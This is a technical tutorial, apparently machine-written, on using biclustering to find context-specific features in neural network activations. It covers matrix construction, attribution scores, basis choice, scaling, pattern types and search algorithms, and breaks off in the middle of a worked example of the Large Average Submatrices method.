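# Biclustering neural network activations: finding features that hold only on some inputs, and telling them from chance

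## What it means for a feature to hold only on some inputs

Biclustering groups the rows and columns of a data table at the same time. It looks for blocks, each made up of some of the rows and some of the columns, whose entries follow a common pattern. Ordinary clustering sorts either all the rows or all the columns into groups. Biologists began using biclustering around 2000 to analyse gene activity, because a set of genes may work together in one tissue or disease and show no connection elsewhere.

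Neural networks raise a similar problem. The numbers inside a network form a table of the same shape, and a pattern in them may hold only on computer code, say, or only after the word "an". Interpretability researchers, who study what networks learn and why they behave as they do, have long found such patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected single neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line lengths or brackets. A neuron that tracks brackets is informative on text with brackets and probably not on much else. Few researchers have applied biclustering directly to networks, though, and most of what we know about its behaviour comes from genomics and statistical theory.

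### The activation matrix and the bicluster

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list that comes out is the layer's activation vector. One coordinate of that vector is a unit; a single neuron is the usual example. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces one activation vector per token. Record the vectors of a layer on many tokens, stack them, and the result is an activation matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Here is an invented one, far smaller than any real case:

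| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D | Unit E | Unit F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | **4** | 9 | 0 | **4** | 1 | 7 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Input 3 | **4** | 1 | 8 | **4** | 7 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Input 5 | **4** | 0 | 0 | **4** | **4** | **4** |
| Input 6 | 0 | 9 | 9 | **4** | **4** | **4** |

A bicluster is a subset I of the rows together with a subset J of the columns, such that the entries where they cross share a stated pattern. Inputs 1, 3 and 5 with units A and D form one, since all six entries equal 4. As this example shows, neither the rows nor the columns need to be adjacent. Equal values are the simplest pattern. Castanho, Aidos and Madeira (2024), in *Biclustering data analysis*, call a bicluster with fewer than two rows or two columns trivial, and analysts often discard those.

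Clustering whole rows misses this block. The usual distance between two inputs is the square root of the summed squared differences over all six units. Inputs 1 and 3 have the same values on A and D, but they are 14.6 apart because they differ on the other four units. Input 1 is closest to input 2 (distance 6.0) and input 3 to input 4 (6.7), so clustering rows would pair them that way and split the bicluster. Clustering whole columns also misses the block, because unit A is 12.7 from unit D and only 6.2 from unit E. In a real layer with thousands of units, agreement on half a dozen of them would affect the total distance even less.

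The table also contains a second bicluster, inputs 5 and 6 with units D, E and F, which shares one entry with the first. A clustering that puts each row in exactly one group cannot represent this overlap. Castanho and colleagues list allowing overlap among the main advantages of biclustering in biology, where one gene can take part in several processes. Text plausibly has similar overlaps, since a word in a code comment belongs to both an English sentence and a program.

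Even a six-by-six table contains 3,249 submatrices with at least two rows and two columns, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the table. A real activation matrix has too many to check them all, and some will fit a pattern by chance.

### Three things that "only on some inputs" can mean

A feature can hold only on some inputs in three ways. A group of units may be active only on certain inputs. Units may be active on all inputs but vary together only on some. Or the same direction in activation space may mean different things in different contexts.

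Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) give a good example of local, or nearly local, activity in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and scored how much each neuron influenced the model's top candidate for the next token. The score is |h × ∂log p/∂h|, where h is the neuron's activation and p is the candidate's probability. It is zero when the neuron is inactive or when a small change in its activation would not affect p. They then linked neurons that repeatedly ranked among the top five in their layers on the same prompts, and searched the resulting graph for dense groups.

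One such group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and together they promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Setting all six to zero changes the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". The search used no labels for grammar, yet 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the causal tests ended in "an". The team also set aside 17 neurons that ranked near the top on more than a fifth of all prompts. Their influence is too widespread to be explained by any particular context.

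Strictly, this is local influence rather than local activity. The method also isn't biclustering, because it groups the columns first and then finds the matching rows by testing. In *Checking Functional Modularity in DNN by Biclustering Task-Specific Hidden Neurons*, Lu and Ester (2019) did apply biclustering to neuron importance scores. They found that small sets of neurons mattered for predicting small sets of inputs, and that the inputs within a bicluster shared features even though the method used no labels. They describe the method as preliminary.

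Local co-variation is harder to see. Suppose two units, u and v, are related by v = u on code and v = −u on prose, and u takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 on four code inputs and again on four prose inputs. The correlation between the units is +1 within code and −1 within prose. Over all eight inputs, the products uv sum to 10 − 10 = 0, so the correlation is exactly zero. Someone who looked only at the correlation over the whole matrix would conclude that the units are unrelated, even though either unit determines the other within each kind of input.

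The overall correlation depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the network. If a share p of the inputs is code, and u has mean zero and the same variance on both kinds of text, the correlation is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is zero only when half the inputs are code. A corpus with 70% code gives 0.4, which looks like an ordinary weak correlation.

Average activity doesn't reveal this either, because both units have a mean of zero on code and on prose. Similarly, *Harnessing the complexity of gene expression data from cancer* simulates two genes whose mean levels stay the same across two conditions while their correlation changes from 0.8 to −0.2. A search for units that switch on in a given context would miss such a pair.

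Geneticists use a measure called liquid association for the two-unit situation. *A method for analyzing censored survival phenotype with gene expression data* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2008) explains that it starts from two genes, X and Y, whose correlation is positive in one state of the cell and negative in another, so the two correlations may cancel overall. A third variable, Z, represents the state. After suitable standardisation, the score is roughly the average of the product XYZ. For the eight inputs above, with Z = +1 on code and −1 on prose, the average of uvZ is 2.5, while the average of uv is 0.

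The calculation needs somebody to supply Z. That is easy for code and prose, but the context that matters may be one nobody thought to label. Biologists often have this problem too. According to *A new dynamic correlation algorithm reveals novel functional aspects*, the cell states in many expression data sets are not observed and must be inferred from the data. Most methods for finding changed correlations do not attempt this. In *Differential co-expression-based detection of conditional relationships in transcriptional data*, Bhuva, Cursons and colleagues (2019) list nine methods that work on groups of genes. Only one of them discovers the conditions itself, so they say it could also count as biclustering. Biclustering is attractive for networks mainly because it returns the subset of inputs along with the subset of units, and the analyst can then read those inputs and look for what they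 have in common.

A feature can also change meaning from one input to another. A direction in activation space is a weighted combination of units, and researchers often find one that separates true statements from false ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted such a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 model. They gave the model yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in and trained a classifier on the activations at the answer token. They then replayed a scripted conversation about the model's own consciousness. Afterward, the direction still separated true from false answers to basic science questions roughly as before. But on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia, it now marked the false answers as true and the true answers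 as false.

The direction might never have tracked truth, only the answer the model expected to give. The experiments tested this by adding training examples in which the user declares an "opposite day" and wants wrong answers, which forces the classifier to find a direction that separates truth from expected behaviour. That direction also flipped. It may still track some third thing that usually goes along with truth, but anyone using it has the same practical problem.

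*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a related instability. For each context, it computes the direction that most promotes words related to a given concept. A direction computed in one context keeps only 10% to 40% of its alignment in another. This is weaker evidence about meaning because it concerns which change to the activations best promotes those words, not what an existing direction represents.

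Using only the activation matrix, biclustering can find units that are active, or that vary together, on some inputs but not others. It cannot detect a shift in what a feature means, because that is a change in how activations relate to something the matrix does not record, such as whether a statement is true.

### From genes to units

In 1972, Hartigan's *Direct Clustering of a Data Matrix* proposed clustering cases and variables simultaneously, and applied the method to the Republican vote in American elections by state and year. Biclustering became popular only after 2000, when Yizong Cheng and George Church published an algorithm for gene expression data, which are tables of how active each gene is in each biological sample. It spread through genomics, where it was used to group patients and link genes with drugs, and later to text mining, recommendation systems and climate science. The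 method suited genomics because much of gene regulation is conditional. For example, *Context Specific and Differential Gene Co-expression Networks via Bayesian Biclustering* (Gao, McDowell and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes genes that vary together in all samples from genes that do so only in some, such as samples from women, and recovers gene networks specific to particular tissues.

When the method is applied to a neural network, units replace genes, inputs replace samples, and activations replace expression levels. A context-specific feature then corresponds to a set of genes that act together only under some conditions. Geneticists often put genes in the rows, but this makes no difference because the definition of a bicluster treats rows and columns alike.

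The analogy is weak in at least two places, one of which is the shape of the table. Expression studies have many more genes than samples because measuring a sample is expensive. Wu and colleagues worked with 295 breast cancer patients, in a field where the genes number in the tens of thousands. Gao and colleagues build strong assumptions of sparsity into their model partly to compensate for having so few samples. With a network, running another input takes very little compute. The six layers that contain the "an" neurons have 86,016 neurons in total, compared with ten million prompts. An algorithm designed to find structure in a few hundred samples may therefore be too slow, and with that many prompts even a negligible regularity can be statistically significant.

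The other weakness is that tokens from one text depend on each other. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected each token's activation vector onto the space spanned by the vectors of the tokens before it, and found that 500 tokens of context accounted for up to 80% of its variance. Any 500 vectors in a space of 4,000 dimensions would account for about an eighth of a random vector's variance, so most of the 80% is real dependence. A million tokens from a thousand documents therefore carry much less information than a million independent samples, and a bicluster with 5,000 rows can come from only a dozen documents. Shilov and colleagues largely avoid the problem by using only the last token of each prompt.

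### Sparse dictionary learning, the usual method

Most researchers who want features without labels use sparse dictionary learning instead. It represents each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set, the dictionary, which it learns from the data. Suppose the dictionary has five directions, among them (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Then the activation vector (3, 1, 4) is 3 times the first plus 1 times the second, and the other three directions have weight 0.

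A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that does this to the activations of a larger one. Its encoder takes an activation vector and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results. An entry, with its direction and its strength on each input, is called a latent. The training loss has two competing terms, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains: one penalizes the difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one, and the other penalizes nonzero strengths. There can be more latents than units, provided few are nonzero at a time. Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024 SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

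Like a bicluster, an SAE latent holds only on some inputs, namely those where its strength is not zero. An SAE could even represent the code-and-prose example, with the directions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for code and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for prose. But each latent keeps one direction across the whole data set, and Lampinen and colleagues argue that SAEs thereby assume a stable meaning, an assumption that fails in the conversations they studied. Lubana and colleagues add that the usual training objective treats the latents at each token as independent of those at every other token, so dependence between tokens is a problem for SAEs as well as for counting rows in biclustering.

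## Building the activation matrix

Before searching for biclusters, the analyst has to decide which number goes in each cell, which units get a column, which inputs get a row, and how to rescale the result. Any of these decisions can create a bicluster or hide one, and a search algorithm cannot correct a poor decision.

### What goes in the cells

The simplest matrix entry is the unit's raw activation. A high activation shows that the unit responds to the input, but the response may have little effect on the rest of the network. Attribution scores, such as h × ∂log p/∂h, come closer to measuring that effect. The size of this score identified the "an" neurons.

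The derivative is the rate at which log p, the log-probability of a candidate next token, changes with the activation h. Multiplying it by h therefore estimates how much log-probability the candidate would lose if h dropped to zero. Suppose one unit has activation 5 and derivative 0.01, and another has activation 0.5 and derivative 2. The first unit's activation is ten times as large, but their scores are 0.05 and 1, so the second unit matters twenty times as much to this prediction.

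The estimate assumes that log p changes linearly as h falls to zero, which is only roughly true. To check the estimate, Shilov and colleagues looked for 28 neurons that earlier researchers had linked to addition in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average scores on addition prompts included 17 of the 28. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 relevant neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) refines the estimate by holding some of the model's nonlinear steps fixed, such as its attention weights, while computing the derivative. This method needed one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for the usual method of averaging derivatives along a path, and it found smaller sets of neurons that did the same job.

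Shilov and colleagues also reran their search for neuron groups with several different scores, each time keeping the five top-scoring neurons per layer. They then counted the prompts on which at least one group passed their causal tests:

| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts with a passing group |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
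| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Groups with neurons shuffled between them | 2.91% |

Activation on its own did no better than shuffling. This comparison favours gradients, since the tests measure whether a group changes the prediction and the gradient is computed from that same prediction. The result suggests that biclusters of raw activations will often have little effect on the model's next word, but it doesn't show that raw activations lack structure.

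The two kinds of score probably also group units differently. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) clustered the hidden units of small fully connected networks using eight similarity measures, some based on how units respond to inputs and others on how units affect the output. Measures of the same type usually gave similar clusters, with little agreement across types. The networks were far simpler than a language model, and the paper did not use biclustering.

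Raw activations are better for finding which inputs a layer represents alike, and attribution is better for finding which units produce a behaviour. But the attribution scores in each row measure effects on only one output, so a unit that stores something the model will need ten tokens later may score near zero on the next token. If the rows of a bicluster share only the word the model is about to produce, the choice of attribution target may have produced the bicluster.

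A third option is to fill the cells with SAE latents, so that a bicluster is a set of latents that activate together on some inputs. This helps when a feature involves many units at once, because the SAE may already represent it as one latent. But the columns then depend on the SAE's training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a block's output from its input. In a dictionary of about 32,000 entries, about 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were near copies of single neurons. In a dictionary of a million entries, only 22,000 had a match. Anyone who finds a bicluster of latents should therefore train a second dictionary and check whether the bicluster appears there too.

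### Which units get a column

A bicluster is a set of rows and columns, so it depends on what the columns are. The first bicluster in the earlier table consists of inputs 1, 3 and 5 with units A and D, and all six entries are 4. Rotating the space by 45 degrees, mixing A with B and D with E, gives the new columns (A + B)/√2, (A − B)/√2, (D + E)/√2 and (D − E)/√2. On the three inputs, the first new column has the values 9.2, 3.5 and 2.8, and the third has 3.5, 7.8 and 5.7. No column now has the same value on all three inputs, so the bicluster is gone. The rotation doesn't change the distances between inputs, so ordinary clustering would still give the same groups. An SAE could also learn the same dictionary, rotated to match.

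Only some parts of a language model have natural axes. In a transformer, the standard design, each token has a vector called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Its coordinates are nearly arbitrary. Apart from some details of normalisation, rotating the stream, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would change the activation matrix but not the model's outputs.

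The choice of axes does matter for the neurons of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), the block in each layer that processes tokens one at a time, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. If the function sets negative values to zero, for instance, it changes (3, −3) to (3, 0), but after a 45-degree rotation the same vector reads (4.2, 0) and the function leaves it unchanged. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how each neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream.

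A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. The usual concern is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that are not at right angles. For example, two units can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is active, with strength 2, the units' activations are about −1 and 1.7. This works well if the features rarely occur together, but when they do, their contributions add up and the activations no longer identify either one.

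Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A rotation can also make neurons polysemantic, even when there are fewer features than neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two concepts. It also reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations capturing over half the variance for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, which shows why many researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons.

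Biclustering can handle a polysemantic neuron by placing it in more than one bicluster. A neuron that responds to both poetry and dice, for example, can belong to one bicluster with the poetry inputs and another with the dice inputs. A feature spread thinly over hundreds of neurons is much harder to find, because its contribution to each neuron's activation may be smaller than the variation from other sources.

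Researchers still disagree about how common such thin features are, and in 2026 several groups found neurons more useful than the older view implied. Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They looked for the smallest set of components that preserves the model's preference for the right verb form when every other component is held at its average value. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect scores, counting a neuron separately at each token position, and about as few SAE latents were needed. When the components were instead the residual-stream coordinates of the same MLP blocks' outputs, the sets had to be roughly 100 times larger. They found the same pattern in two Gemma 2 models. The comparison illustrates basis dependence, since a block's output is only a weighted sum of its neurons.

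In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary text instead of one grammatical task. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Cammarata, a member of the same team, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay's working hypothesis is that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in a well-known early image model, and that architectural faults and weak tools made them look incoherent.

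*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The Qwen experiment had also left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%. These results are consistent with the 200 neurons for verb agreement, because preserving one choice between two verb forms takes far fewer neurons than preserving every prediction in a text. But a bicluster of a few dozen neurons will usually be a small part of what the model is doing on the bicluster's inputs.

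Neurons also miss some specific features. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each. For 75.6% of the phrases, the transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in the text that activated it most, while the neuron did so for almost none. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. A combination of neurons might still identify a phrase that no single neuron does, and a bicluster could in principle find that combination, but this test didn't cover combinations.

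Neurons seem the best default for the columns, with latents in a second matrix for features that neurons miss. The raw residual stream is a poor choice. Mixture-of-experts models need extra care, because a neuron has no activation on tokens that the router sends elsewhere. If the analyst fills those cells with zeros, every expert forms a large block with its own tokens, and a search will mostly find the router's assignments. inneratom-ai found a related effect in two such models, where an expert's neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens it received, but looked almost as selective when ordinary clustering was used to group the same tokens. Searching one expert at a time, on its own tokens only, avoids the empty cells.

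### Which inputs get a row

The rows limit which contexts the search can find. If a context comes up once in 100,000 tokens, a random sample of a million contains about ten examples, too few for most algorithms to detect. Shilov and colleagues drew most of their ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and added about half a million chosen for particular contexts, including source code in 16 programming languages, quiz questions, and places where a text switches language. They report that the groups they found still depended on the data.

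Adding rare contexts changes every unit's mean and standard deviation over the matrix, so the standardised values of all the other rows change too. It's safer to compute the means and standard deviations on a random sample and use them to standardise every row, including the added ones.

The sample can also make neurons look more or less interpretable, as testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. For example, a neuron that responds to both chess and tax law seems to respond only to chess in a corpus without tax law. Running the search again on a different corpus is a simple check for this.

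Near-duplicate texts are a more basic problem. A cookie notice copied across a thousand websites gives a thousand almost identical rows, which form a strong bicluster because they agree on every unit. Analysts should remove these copies before the search. A bicluster that includes nearly all the columns is a common sign that some copies remain.

Another choice is how many token positions to take from each document. Using every token takes little extra compute, since the model processes all of them anyway, but neighbouring tokens are far from independent. Using only the last token of each prompt avoids most of that dependence but misses neurons that are active only at earlier positions. Shilov and colleagues give the example of "2+5=", where some neurons may process the numbers at earlier positions and others add them at the end. Their method captures only the neurons that add. A reasonable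 compromise is to take a few random positions per document and store the document's ID with each row, so that one can later count documents as well as tokens.

### Scaling

Units differ in their typical activation and in how much it varies, and the treatment of these differences can decide which bicluster a search returns. In this invented example, each cell gives the raw activation and then the standardised one, which is the raw value minus the unit's mean, divided by its standard deviation:

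| | Unit P | Unit Q | Unit R | Unit S | Unit T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 20 → 0 | 15 → 0 | 0 → −1 | 0 → −1 | 0 → −1 |
| Input 2 | 21 → 1.4 | 14 → −1.4 | 0 → −1 | 0 → −1 | 0 → −1 |
| Input 3 | 19 → −1.4 | 15 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.01 → 1 |
| Input 4 | 20 → 0 | 16 → 1.4 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.01 → 1 |

A search for raw values above 10 returns P and Q on all four inputs. These units are always on, so the block does not depend on context. A search for standardised values of at least 1 returns R, S and T on inputs 3 and 4. This is better, but T is included only because standardising made its difference of 0.01 as large as R's difference of 2. Centring, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, removes the always-on block and keeps T's difference negligible.

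Centring isn't always better. Lange and colleagues cite an argument that a unit's variance carries information and should stay in the measure, but they also worry that a few highly variable units could dominate, so they ran every measure both ways. The analyst has probably normalised too little if the same units turn up in every bicluster, and too much if many of the units in a bicluster barely vary. The problem grows when the matrix combines several layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that activation sizes differ a lot between layers in some models, and they set thresholds separately for each layer.

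Standardising can also produce extreme values. Suppose a unit is 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is about 0.01, so its single active value becomes about 100. Outliers cause a similar problem in genetics. *Finding Large Average Submatrices in High Dimensional Data* (Shabalin, Weigman and colleagues, 2009) searches for blocks with a high average and judges them against normally distributed noise. It warns that outliers can produce blocks that look highly significant but have very few samples or genes. For example, a block with one entry of 40 and nine zeros has an average of 4, which is nearly 13 standard deviations above the expected average of ten independent standard normal values.

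To fix this, they standardised the columns, compared the entries with a normal distribution on a quantile plot, and replaced each entry x with sign(x) log(1 + |x|). The transform keeps the sign and turns 100 into 4.6 and 1 into 0.7. On their breast and lung cancer data, the result matched the normal distribution very well. It may not work as well on network activations. SAE latents are zero on most inputs, and the transform keeps equal values equal, so the spike created by those zeros remains. The significance scores rely on the entries being close to normal, so the quantile plot is worth checking again after the transform.

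Another option is to binarise the matrix, replacing each entry with 1 if it passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Some findings in networks support this. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, while its weaker ones are more mixed. They keep roughly the 50 strongest activations per token. A per-token threshold can exclude units with small activations entirely, whereas a percentile threshold for each unit gives every unit some active inputs, including units like T. Either way, binarising discards the differences among strong values, so it is the wrong choice for finding units that vary together by degrees.

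The lower percentile matters because neurons in most current models can be strongly negative or strongly positive. These neurons multiply two weighted sums of the layer's input, one of them passed through a gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that strong positive and strong negative activations respond to nearly unrelated directions in the input and push the output in opposite directions. They therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign, and a biclustering matrix can do the same by giving each neuron two columns. Taking absolute values would merge the two features. It would also erase the difference between code and prose in the earlier example, where v = u on code and v = −u on prose, since |u| and |v| are equal on every input.

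## Choosing a pattern and searching for it

Once the matrix is ready, the analyst has to decide what the entries of a bicluster should have in common. Most search algorithms look for one kind of pattern and miss blocks that follow another.

### Patterns

Castanho and colleagues give formulas for the main patterns in numerical data. In the formulas below, b_ij is the entry in row i and column j of the bicluster, μ is one number for the whole bicluster, and α_i and β_j are adjustments for the row and column.

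| Pattern | Rule | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | b_ij = μ | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Constant columns | b_ij = β_j | 4, 1, 7 | 4, 1, 7 | 4, 1, 7 |
| Additive | b_ij = μ + α_i + β_j | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 7 | 4, 6, 9 |
| Multiplicative | b_ij = μ × α_i × β_j | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 8 | 3, 6, 12 |
| Order-preserving | every row ranks the columns alike | 1, 9, 2 | 0, 5, 4 | 3, 8, 7 |

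The additive block has μ = 1, α = (0, 1, 3) and β = (0, 2, 5). The multiplicative block has μ = 1, α = (1, 2, 3) and β = (1, 2, 4). In every row of the order-preserving block, the first column has the smallest value and the second has the largest.

Raw activations are almost never exactly equal, so a constant block in a network is usually a block of ones in a binarised matrix, meaning that every unit in the block fires on every input in it. Constant columns would mean that the layer responds in nearly the same way to every input in the block, as it might if they all ended in the same word.

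The multiplicative pattern is the most natural one for activations. If a feature is a direction in activation space with weight w_j on unit j, and it has strength s_i on input i, then it adds s_i × w_j to that unit's activation. This is the multiplicative rule with α_i = s_i and β_j = w_j. The fit is only approximate because other features add to the same cells.

In an additive block, each input shifts all the block's units by the same amount, which is less plausible when units differ in scale. Additive searches are still useful because taking logarithms turns products into sums, so a multiplicative block with positive entries becomes additive.

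Order-preserving blocks allow any distortion that keeps the ranking, but blocks with few units often appear by chance. Three units can be ranked in six ways, so if they are unrelated, about 167,000 of a million inputs will put them in any given order. With ten units, the share drops to one in 3.6 million. Inactive units are also a problem, because a row of zeros has no order.

The choice of pattern determines which contexts a search can find. In the earlier example of two units, v = u on code and v = −u on prose. The code inputs give the pairs (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which fit both the additive and the multiplicative pattern. The prose inputs give (−2, 2), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, −2), which fit only the multiplicative pattern, with a factor of 1 for u and −1 for v. No additive rule fits them because v − u ranges from 4 to −4, and no fixed order holds because u is below v on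 half the inputs and above it on the other half. A search for blocks with a high average finds neither context, because both average zero.

One remedy is to add a sign-flipped copy of each neuron as an extra column. An additive search can then find u and −v, which are equal on prose inputs. Another is to split each neuron into a positive and a negative column, which also lets a search for high averages find the blocks. But this divides each context in two, because u and v are both positive on half of the code inputs and both negative on the other half.

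### Why exhaustive search fails

Each row and each column is either in a submatrix or out of it, so a matrix with n rows and m columns has 2^(n+m) submatrices. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so with a million inputs the number of submatrices has about 305,000 digits.

A clever algorithm could skip most candidate blocks, but even the simplest version of the problem, finding the largest block of ones in a binarised matrix, is hard in the worst case. The matrix is equivalent to a graph with a point for each input, a point for each unit, and an edge between an input and a unit wherever their cell is 1. A block of ones is then a biclique, a set of inputs and a set of units with every possible edge between them, and the largest block is the biclique with the most edges. *Nonnegative Factorization and The Maximum Edge Biclique Problem* (2008) cites a proof that deciding whether a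 graph contains a biclique with at least B edges is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The difficulty depends on what the search maximises. Finding the biclique with the most points, rather than the most edges, takes only polynomial time (*Graphical and algebraic methods for Boolean factoring*, 2026). But that search would be of little use here, because it can favour a single unit over a larger block. A unit that fires on 30,000 inputs makes a biclique with 30,001 points and 30,000 cells, while a block of 1,000 inputs and 50 units has only 1,050 points but 50,000 cells.

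NP-completeness describes the worst case, and an actual activation matrix may be easier to search. Still, most practical algorithms look for good blocks without guaranteeing that they will find the best one.

### Cheng and Church: deleting what does not fit

Cheng and Church's algorithm looks for additive blocks. It scores a block by its mean squared residue, also called the H-score:

H(I, J) = the average over the block of (a_ij − a_iJ − a_Ij + a_IJ)²

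Here a_ij is an entry, a_iJ and a_Ij are the means of its row and column within the block, and a_IJ is the mean of the whole block. A perfectly additive block scores 0. If the middle entry of the additive example above were 13 instead of 4, H would rise from 0 to 4. The middle row and the middle column would each have an average squared residue of 8, compared with 2 for the other rows and columns, so the algorithm would delete either the middle row or the middle column first.

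The search starts with the whole matrix and keeps deleting the rows and columns that contribute most to H, until H falls below a threshold δ. It then adds back any rows and columns that fit the remaining block well. To find another bicluster, it overwrites the first with random numbers and starts again. In the two-unit example, H is 0 on code, 2.5 on prose and 1.25 on all eight inputs. Deletion therefore removes the prose inputs one by one and leaves only the code inputs.

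The threshold, δ, is the most important setting. When Shabalin and colleagues ran the method on gene expression data from 117 breast tumours with the default δ of 0.5, the first bicluster included most of the genes and samples and left little for later searches, so they had to lower δ to 0.1.

The score also has a bias towards small blocks, which Di Iorio, Chiaromonte and Cremona (2019), in *On the bias of H-scores for comparing biclusters*, proved for additive blocks with random noise. If H̄_n is the average score of all sub-blocks with n rows and a fixed set of columns, then

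H̄_(n+1) = H̄_n × n² / (n² − 1)

The same holds for columns. The bias arises because the score compares noisy entries with row and column means calculated from those same entries, and in a small block the means follow the noise closely. With noise of variance σ², the formula implies an expected score of σ² × (n − 1)(p − 1)/(np) for n rows and p columns. That is 0.25σ² for a 2 by 2 block, 0.44σ² for 3 by 3 and 0.81σ² for 10 by 10. In a standardised matrix of pure noise, with σ² = 1, a typical 3 by 3 block would pass the default threshold of 0.5.

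Multiplying H by np/((n − 1)(p − 1)) removes the bias. Di Iorio and colleagues recommend adjusting δ for size as well. The correction hardly matters for the large blocks one hopes to find in a network, since it raises the score of a block with 1,000 inputs and 50 units by only 2%.

Blocks of zeros are a greater problem in networks. They have a residue of exactly 0, and both binarised matrices and matrices of SAE latents are mostly zeros. The same problem occurs in genomics, where Serin and Vingron (2011) note in *DeBi* that the algorithm produces large biclusters containing genes that are not expressed. An analyst can rule out blocks of zeros by requiring each unit to vary by some minimum amount within the block, but this also rules out constant columns.

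Overwriting a bicluster with noise makes later biclusters rarely reuse its cells, though they can reuse its rows or columns. It also damages any other bicluster that shares cells with it. A matrix of a million inputs and 14,336 units takes up 57 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and every round of deletion has to go through what is left of it. Deleting one row at a time would take hundreds of thousands of rounds, so implementations delete many at once, removing every row whose residue is more than a set multiple of the block's H. Shabalin and colleagues set this multiple to 1.2.

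### Large Average Submatrices: alternating between rows and columns

The Large Average Submatrices algorithm (LAS) of Shabalin and colleagues looks for blocks with a high average, which amounts to a constant pattern plus noise. For a block of k rows and l columns, if the columns are known, the best rows are the k with the largest sums over those columns. The best columns for a known set of rows can be found the same way. The algorithm therefore starts from l random columns and alternates between choosing rows and choosing columns until the block stops changing.

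Here is a run on an invented matrix with k = l = 2:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D | Unit E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Input 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Input 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

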